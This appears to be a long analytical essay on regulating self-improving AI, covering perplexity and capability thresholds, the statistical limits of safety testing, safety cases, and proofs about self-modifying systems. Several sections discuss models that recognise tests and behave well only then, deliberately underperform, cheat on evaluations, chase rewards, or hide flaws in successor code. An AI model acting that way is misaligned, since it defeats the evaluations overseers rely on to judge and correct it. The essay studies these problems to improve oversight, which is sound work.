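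Less than three years later, OpenAI had a model producing groundbreaking mathematics, for vastly less money. The link between loss and imitation may be right, but a machine can do good mathematics without writing exactly as a person would. Yudkowsky replied to Pachocki's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a limit, because whoever sets it has to guess what a model just below it will be able to do.

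### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The table gives some of the figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. The capability scores are on AECI, Anthropic's own index.

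| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, far below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, a much more capable model. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, and some text is easier to predict than other text. Models also split text into pieces differently. If a model in the four-word example split each word in two and gave each whole word the same probability as before, the product would still be 1/64, but with eight pieces the perplexity would fall to 1.68. Companies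 could solve this by agreeing on a text and dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters, but they would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. A loss limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher.

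Loss and capability can also change at different speeds. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Capability indices show no comparable jump. One hypothesis from METR researchers, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use extra output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

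Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A company could make its loss look worse by changing the last steps of pretraining or by using test text in an unfamiliar format, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Kaplan argues that a score like AECI is harder to lower because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. But a company that runs its own capability tests can also lower its score by putting little effort into elicitation, and its customers wouldn't notice. Outside testers would be useful with either measure.

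The remaining objection is that, under a limit on loss, companies could take a smaller pretrained model and give it much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan believes this would be more dangerous, because a badly designed task can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. In an automated audit of four Claude models, where higher scores mean worse behaviour, scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, partly because the largest model also seemed most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because its models can do more without visible reasoning as their loss falls. It's unclear which danger is greater, but Kaplan is surely right that companies would shift their effort towards whatever the limit didn't cover.

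Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. A capability index would be a better single trigger than loss, but it isn't precise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6 (range 156.1 to 161.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9), so a threshold of 160 would fall inside both ranges. The score also depends on who calculates it. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5, while Anthropic gives it 169.9.

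### Can there be a universal test?

Perplexity depends on a choice of text, and an index depends on a choice of benchmarks. Some theorists have tried to avoid such choices by defining intelligence over every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence we want to measure.
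- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

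An agent therefore scores high if it does well in many environments, and simple ones count most. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

Nobody can compute this score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method can find K. Someone who has a 50-bit program for an environment can't be sure it's the shortest without knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those may run forever, and Turing proved that no program can always tell which ones will.

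The formula still requires someone to choose a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can change the scores drastically. The weights are also a problem for a regulator, because simulating an AI laboratory would take an enormous program, so the weight on AI research would be close to zero. Two agents could have almost the same score even if only one of them could design its successor.

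José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe brought the idea closer to a real test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They replaced K with a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure can be computed, because a tester can give up on programs that run too long. The test uses a sample of environments in which random behaviour earns nothing on average. It starts with short, simple exercises, then makes them harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more reliable score.

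In 2011, a team that included both of them tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns which actions earn rewards. The two got similar scores, although people can do far more. The exercises were probably too simple to reveal the difference, and harder ones would have required the testers to decide which kinds of difficulty matter.

### What a system could become

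Any score from such a test describes an agent as it is now. In *On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom* (2013), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe distinguish this actual ability from potential ability, which depends on how likely a system is to acquire an ability it lacks, and how quickly. A child who can't read has high potential for reading, while an adult who still can't read after years of lessons may have low potential.

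A useful measure has to include how much help a system would need to acquire an ability and how likely it is to get that help. If the measure counted every ability a system could ever acquire, every computer would need a licence, because even an empty computer, which can't play chess, could play better than any person with the right program.

A model's potential matters for self-improvement because a model that fails a research task in March may succeed in April after more training, possibly training that it designed. Perplexity also looks like a better measure of potential than Kaplan's comparison suggests. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss because loss measures the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning developed o1 further. A regulator concerned with what GPT-4.5 could become might have been right to worry about it more than about o3, even though o3 was already more capable.

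A regulator could measure potential more directly by giving testers a fixed budget, say $1 million, to train the model further and then testing it again. But the result would depend on the testers' skill and budget. A company with a hundred times as much to spend, or a better training method, might make the same model much more capable.

### Compute, revenue and tiers

A company can estimate training compute before training starts, which is an advantage over any test score. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard limits on the computing used to train and to run AI systems. The limit on running them matters because a modest model can become more capable if it has longer to work on a problem.

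But training compute has become a poor guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. According to 机器之心, the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4.5, one of the few models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26, scores 137 on AECI, over 30 points below Fable 5. The 10^26 threshold used in California and New York can therefore cover an obsolete model while leaving out some of the best ones.

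Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the European Union already uses. That would help for a while. But Epoch AI estimates that, for basic training methods, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold every 15 months to four years, so a fixed threshold would eventually have the same problem. Lowering it again would cover more models that are far behind the frontier.

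Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but not to whether its model is dangerous. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale may have no revenue. California and New York apply their main duties only to companies that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, which spares small companies but makes the laws more likely to miss a dangerous model. If each threshold alone missed 20% of dangerous models, and the misses were independent, a law that required both would miss 36%. A law that required either would miss only 4% but would cover many more harmless models.

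The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Anthony Aguirre leads, has proposed tiers of requirements based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) explains them. A system that is weak in all three faces no special requirements. If it's strong in two, its developer must register before training it and have a safety case approved before deploying it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. If the system is strong in all three, a national authority must also approve a safety and security plan before training. The scheme would prohibit systems above a separate compute cap.

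These tiers reflect what people fear more closely than compute or revenue does. A model that answers questions brilliantly but can't act alone is less likely to run a research programme than one that can. But somebody still has to define "strong", and autonomy isn't fixed, since a developer can increase it in an afternoon by adding tools and a program that keeps the model working. A specialist model that could do AI research but little else would be strong in only two of the three, so it could avoid the approval before training that the riskiest systems need.

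| Trigger | Dangerous systems it can miss | Harmless systems it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Models that gained their ability through reinforcement learning | Good predictors of text that nobody has trained to act |
| Capability index | Specialists in AI research, and models tested with little elicitation | Good all-rounders that add little to AI research |
| Training compute | Efficient models, and small ones that run for a long time | Large models with outdated training methods |
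| Revenue | Models from rich laboratories with no products | Ordinary models from large companies |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Narrow research systems, and models that gain autonomy after assessment | Capable general assistants under close supervision |

### Uneven ability

Even a perfectly measured average would hide differences between abilities. Suppose one model scores 70 on coding, research judgement and vision, while another scores 95, 95 and 20. Both average 70, but the second is much more likely to speed up AI research, since most of that work involves text and code.

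Real models also have uneven abilities. OpenAI's agents succeed about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that serves models to users, and an overall success rate would hide this difference.

A regulator concerned about self-improvement should care most about how well a model does AI research at its best. A model that misreads simple pictures might still write excellent training code, and one success in ten attempts at an experiment may be enough if a computer can check the results. A model's worst results matter more when people rely on it to supervise other models, because one missed problem could spread to the next model.

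A law aimed at self-improvement would therefore do better to test AI research ability directly and use a general measure only to decide which models to test. A low compute threshold could do this at little expense, provided officials could add smaller models, as they can in the European Union. The best reason to add one may be how its developer uses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a small model took over most of a company's AI research, the first measurement would show it, whatever the model's perplexity.

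## How much does passing a test prove?

Suppose a developer wants a new model to write the code and training data for its successor, and someone worries that the model will hide a flaw in them. The developer could answer this worry by showing either that the model cannot hide a flaw well enough to fool the engineers who check its work, or that it will not hide one even though it can.

### "It cannot" and "it will not"

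In a capability test of the first claim, testers would tell the model to hide flaws, help it as much as they could, and see whether the engineers caught every flaw. In an alignment test of the second claim, they would give the model ordinary work and the opportunity to plant a flaw, then check whether it did.

A model's inability to do something dangerous is more reassuring than its unwillingness, because inability doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do or who controls it. But a capability test is much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. For example, if a model hides a flaw well even once, it has shown that it can hide flaws. If it never manages to, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have used a clumsy prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon, or the model may not have been trying.

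An alignment test samples only a few of the situations a model will meet, so passing one can't prove that the model will never misbehave. Even a single situation can take thousands of trials to test properly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each request once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

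*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out harmful capabilities or behaviours. It mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw that nobody discovered until after the model's release.

### What better elicitation finds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much ability a weak test can miss. It varied one part of elicitation, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process before testers stop it.

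AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On hacking tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. A regulator who tested only at the lower limit would have underestimated that time horizon by a factor of seven. AISI also has a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

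A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. Under a fixed limit, a model that could do a week of research may therefore get the same score as one that couldn't. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so testers who keep last year's limit will underestimate progress. On hacking tasks, the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

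Extra tokens don't help with every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, as it can in much of AI engineering.

Test results also depend on the prompts and tools used to elicit a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between versions of a model.

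Testers can reduce the problem by running a model at several limits and plotting its scores. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, failure is better evidence of inability, though someone may later find a better prompt or tool. Scores can also be too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model completed a task before they credit it with the ability.

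### How a pass changes the odds

Suppose 1% of the models that reach a test are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous ones and 8,910 of the safe ones, so a model that passes has a 0.22% chance of being dangerous (20 in 8,930). If weak elicitation means the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, it passes 70 of them, and that chance rises to 0.78% (70 in 8,980).

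Passing the stronger test divides the odds of danger by 4.5, while passing the weaker one divides them by only about 1.3. These factors are the same whatever the starting odds, so the risk after a pass depends heavily on the risk before it.

| Chance of danger before the test | Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.78% |
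| 20% | 80% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 16% |

A pass is therefore least reassuring for the models that people have most reason to fear. In the 1% case, the stronger test flags 1,070 models, of which only 80 are dangerous. Whether catching those 80 justifies delaying the other 990 depends on how much harm the delays would do compared with a disaster.

The 80% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Medical researchers can measure how many cases a test catches by trying it on patients they know to be ill, but nobody has a large collection of dangerous frontier models. Testers can instead train models to hide an ability and count how many of those models they catch. That gives some idea of the catch rate, though a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

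A second test helps if it can catch models the first one missed. Two independent tests of the stronger kind would together divide the odds by about 20, reducing a 1% risk to about 0.05%. But if both tests use the same weak prompt, they will probably miss the same models, so passing the second adds almost no evidence.

### What does a clean record show?

An alignment test often produces a count, such as 3,000 trials without any misbehaviour. If every trial has the same chance p of going wrong, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record over n trials is

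(1 − p)^n.

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean record therefore gives 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 trials. Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Testers would need about three million clean trials to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million tasks. Even that may not be enough, because a model that does a million tasks a day would misbehave about once a day at that rate.

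A large company can afford three million trials. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so three million would cost $30 million. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion runs and cost $30 billion, which the company could not afford.

Software engineers reached the same conclusion decades ago. Aircraft computers were supposed to have around a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see such a system fail once if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

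Engineers also fix the bugs they find, so a program might become reliable faster than this suggests. Butler and Finelli checked this with data from an experimental program. After one fix it failed on 98% of inputs, and after six it failed on fewer than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target. Because the common bugs show up early and the rarer ones take longer to find, finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

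*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who is much more confident than that needs other evidence.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their paper of twenty years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their complaint that aviation authorities demanded an extremely low failure rate and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a weaker form of certification. Laws that check whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework make a similar substitution.

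This pessimism doesn't apply to all software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) notes that many programs inside machines are small enough to test millions of times. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off settings has about 134 million possible inputs, and a modest 32-core computer could try them all within a day. By contrast, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can produce about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens.

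For an agent, it isn't even obvious what counts as a trial. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which two early Gemini models had to implement a research paper. The testers split the task into four steps and ran each model ten times from the start of each step. Each model failed all 40 of its runs.

That record is compatible with a success rate of about 9% at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which would happen about once in 16,600 tries. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance of that within ten attempts is almost 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the same 40 failures can support a claim that the risk of completion is below 1% over 185 attempts in the first case, but over only 10 in the second.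 AI research agents normally save their work, so the second case is usually more realistic.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can get more information from each trial by estimating how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, even if the model didn't give that answer in the test, and then ranking the prompts by risk. With 1,000 prompts, testers can see how much the risk rises between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%, roughly the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

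One study used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and it would help a developer decide what to fix before release. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal threshold. The study's forecasts for the riskiest prompt were also too low 34% of the time, and underestimating risk is the dangerous kind of error.

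The method assumes that people will use the model on the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, and that the riskiest test prompts belong to the same trend as the riskiest real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for what can go wrong if they don't. Suppose a fraction ε of situations trigger a completely separate kind of failure. The chance that none of these situations appears in m tests, but at least one appears in N real uses, is

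(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If one situation in 100,000 exposes a problem, and a model faces 1,000 tests and then a million real tasks, there is about a 99% chance that the problem will appear in the real tasks but not in the tests. In that case, no trend in the test results would reveal it, because the tests would contain no example of it.

Another approach makes the failure more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully in 100 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is 2,000 times more likely than in the original model. The original model's rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to get equally good estimates.

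Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead, and they have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models, where they could verify the answers independently. For the rarest events on GPT-2, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16. Other estimators do worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that existing ones are fragile for the rarest events and can wrongly return zero.

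These methods could eventually make three billion trials unnecessary. They require access to the model's internals, so a law would have to give outside testers more than the remote access they often get now. Testers also have to know in advance which failure they are looking for.

### If a model behaves differently when tested

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Both assumptions fail if the model can recognise a test. Frontier models can often tell tests from real use, and they may deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists this possibility as one reason to distrust benchmark scores.

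A model might misbehave once in 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of catching it misbehaving at least once. If it recognised 99% of tests, it would misbehave in one in 100,000 trials, and the chance of catching it in 3,000 trials would fall to 3%.

More trials would help in that example, because the model sometimes fails to distinguish the test from real use. They wouldn't help if some feature of the test let the model identify it every time. The same feature would then affect every trial, so three million trials would reveal no more about the model's behavior in real use than one would.

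Because a dangerous model might recognise trials and behave safely during them, clean trials can reduce the risk only so far. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance that it recognises every trial. Even after unlimited clean trials, there is still about a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. To reduce that further, the testers would need different evidence, such as tests that look more like real work, records of the model's actual use, or an examination of its internal workings.

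A model that fails a test on purpose creates the same problem for the claim that it cannot do something. A capability test assumes that the model is trying, and only a model that behaves as intended can be relied on to try. The evidence about what a model can do therefore includes evidence about how it is disposed to behave.

### Do tests of AI need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that tests of cars and drugs are informative because a causal theory connects the test to later use. The force on a car in a crash is its mass times its deceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Similarly, pharmacology explains why a dose that is safe for some patients should be safe for others of similar weight.

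Nobody has such a theory for AI models, which learn whatever patterns in their training data help them predict. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. It passes a test in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. The toy may have learned to refuse anything that contains "help", in which case it will answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no test, however large, can currently show how a model will behave later.

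That conclusion is too strong, because a random sample can be informative without any theory. If a regulator tested the toy on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those children actually make, many of the dangerous ones wouldn't contain "help", and the toy would fail. If a toy handled all 3,000 correctly, the regulator could be 95% confident that it would mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests, whatever it had learned. Opinion polls also work without a theory of why people vote as they do.

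Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers will keep changing a model until it passes, even if the questions are secret. This is a serious problem, because a developer that submits 20 bad models, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Using new questions each time wouldn't prevent this, so a regulator would have to count the attempts and demand a longer clean record after each failure.

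Regularities can also partly substitute for a theory. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so one that fails nearly every one-hour task is very unlikely to complete a week-long project of the same kind. This regularity is less reliable than the physical law behind a crash test, because a pattern that holds on average can fail for a particular task. For example, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

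The objection is strongest when regulators can't sample the tasks a system will face. They can collect children's requests to a toy, but not the research problems that a model will meet after it has changed how its laboratory works. Littlewood and Strigini noticed a similar difficulty with ordinary software in 1993. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, but a program may handle a heavy load and then fail on one unusual combination of inputs. So Stanovsky and colleagues are wrong about tests in general, but right about the cases that matter most for self-improving AI.

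They would require human oversight for every high-risk use of AI, regardless of test scores, and warn that the overseer mustn't become a "rubber stamp". In AI research, that will be hard to avoid if the model works much faster than the people who check it.

### What a pass can support

Testing is still useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability warns people before anyone gets hurt, without the need for a statistical argument. Tests also correct mistaken expectations. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), a paper on software standards, argues that only testing can validate engineers' understanding of the real world, including the people who operate a system.

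A regulator can also use tests to clear weak models, if it leaves a margin for better elicitation. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. A model that scores 30 minutes would reach only 3.5 hours after a sevenfold improvement like the one AISI found, so the regulator can clear it with some confidence. A model that scores 10 hours might reach 70, so the regulator can't clear it on its score alone. Testers can then concentrate on the few models near the threshold.

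For those models, a developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. The method comes from older industries, and Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The argument in a safety case has to cover a particular use in a particular setting, so the developer has to explain why a test result matters.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, which argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into specific abilities that the system must not have and gives evidence that it lacks each one. A case that a model cannot automate AI research might depend on the following claims.

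| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the abilities that matter | Researchers' review of the tasks | Nobody has a good test of research judgement |
| The model scores well below the threshold | Test results | There were too few trials |
| The testers brought out its full ability | Scores that level off as token limits rise | Someone finds a better tool |
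| The model was trying | Checks for deliberate failure | The model hides its ability too well |
| The model will stay as it was | Limits on new tools and further training | An upgrade makes the results out of date |

The main claim holds only if all five premises are true. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. The test score directly supports just one of them, so a regulator who looks only at the score is assuming the other four.

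Doubt about the argument for a model's safety can also matter more than the estimated risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and that expert judgement will probably always play some part. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model's chance of causing a disaster is at most one in 10,000, but knows nothing about the remaining 1%. The overall chance could be as high as about 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit. Extra trials that lowered the claimed limit to one in a million would hardly change the overall chance.

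A good track record adds less assurance than developers might hope. If a company's last ten models were all safe, and we knew nothing else, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. This assumes the new model is similar to the old ones, but a frontier model is supposed to be more capable than any before it.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also stops working as models improve. Once a model can automate research, its developer has to argue that it will not misuse that ability, or that safeguards would stop it. The evidence that it will not misuse the ability is weaker, particularly if the model can recognise tests. Regulators can therefore use a capability threshold to identify when developers can no longer rely on a model's inability, but a model above the threshold needs a different kind of safety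 case.

A safety case also has to change with the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. An AI system that kept rewriting itself would need new evidence for every version, unless a formal proof could cover later versions in advance.

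## Can safety be proved for a system that changes itself?

A test covers a sample of situations, while a proof can cover all of them. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without trying every pair. With a similar proof that an AI system was safe, a developer would not have to worry about rare failures that tests had missed, and the proof might even cover versions the system hadn't written yet. Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem both limit such proofs, though neither rules them out as completely as it first seems to.

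### Rice's theorem and containment

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice showed that if some programs have a behaviour, such as printing the word "boom", and others lack it, no program can always tell correctly whether a given program has it.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect boom-checker and wanted to know whether a program T stops. They could write a new program that runs T silently and then prints "boom". It prints "boom" only if T stops, so the checker's answer would also tell them whether T stops. No program can do that for every T, so there can't be a perfect boom-checker. With small changes, the same trick works for any other behaviour.

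*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible. It defines containment as a strategy that stops a machine whenever its program would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, including one that runs another program, T, and then hurts someone. Perfect containment would require knowing whether T ever stops, and no general method can determine that for every program. By the same reasoning, no program can reliably recognise a superintelligence.

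The mathematics is correct, but as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out, it only rules out a method that works for every program. A developer can try to prove something about one program, and can refuse to run any program it isn't sure about. That policy could still keep people safe, but it would block some harmless programs, so it doesn't count as containment under the 2016 definition.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016, the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a machine-checked proof and confirmed the record, though there is still no general method for deciding whether a program will stop. Larger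 programs can be far harder, since the six-state record in 2016 was more than 10^36,534 steps.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a run with a time limit. To find out whether a program prints "boom" in its first million steps, someone can run it for a million steps. Similarly, if a language model can read and write only a limited amount of text, someone could in principle check its answer to every possible prompt, but there are far too many prompts to do this in practice.

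Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which uses proofs to establish what software will do, works only for restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence that tackled epidemics or poverty would have the state of the whole world as its input. They dismiss proofs about particular programs too quickly, but they have a point that the world makes safety harder to prove. A program's code alone determines whether it prints "boom", but whether its output hurts anyone also depends on conditions outside the program.

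### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes. A part of the code called the proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs. The machine makes a rewrite when the searcher proves both that it would raise the expected score and that making it now is better than searching for another. Because of the second condition, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

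A rewrite can change any part of the code. According to a later summary in *2006* (2007), it can even destroy the proof searcher if the machine has proved that doing so is worthwhile.

The guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the function leaves out something people care about, the machine could correctly prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful. A false axiom about the environment could have the same result.

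The machine would also reject many good changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any system that demands a proof of improvement will miss infinitely many real improvements. To show that a new program is better, the system may have to prove that the old one would have run forever without giving an answer, and no sound proof system can do this in every case. This is tolerable for safety, because a system that rejects a good change is no worse than before, but it could be a serious commercial handicap against rivals that don't wait for proofs.

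### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Yudkowsky favoured proof for some kinds of self-modification because small risks add up. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting a system's goals, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites will do so. If the system proves each rewrite safe, the proofs can be wrong only if an axiom is false, and that risk doesn't grow with every rewrite. He made this argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about a 2013 paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. They studied agents that approve building similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

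Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. A wants to build a more capable agent, B, that will follow the same rule and use the same theory. A can't list everything B will do, because B will think of things A can't. So A would like to argue that B acts only on proofs in T, that anything T proves is true, and that B's actions will therefore be safe.

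The trouble is the claim that anything T proves is true. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 1 = 2.

The proof resembles the puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then pigs can fly". We can use a method of Kurt Gödel's to write a statement L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". We also assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

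1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical job. Put together, these give P. So if T proves L, then T proves P.
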